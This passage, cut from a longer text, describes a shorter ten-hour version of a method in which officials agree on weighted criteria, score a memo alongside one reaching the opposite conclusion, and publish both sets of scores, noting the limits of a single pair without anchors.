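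A shorter version for the single memo due next month would take about ten hours. The officials agree on three criteria and their weights by email, separately score the memo and one with the opposite conclusion, and publish both sets of scores with reasons. Without anchors, they should expect a larger gap between their scores, like the 2.3 points in the second row of the example. With only one pair of memos, they also can't be confident how much of the gap depends on the conclusion.
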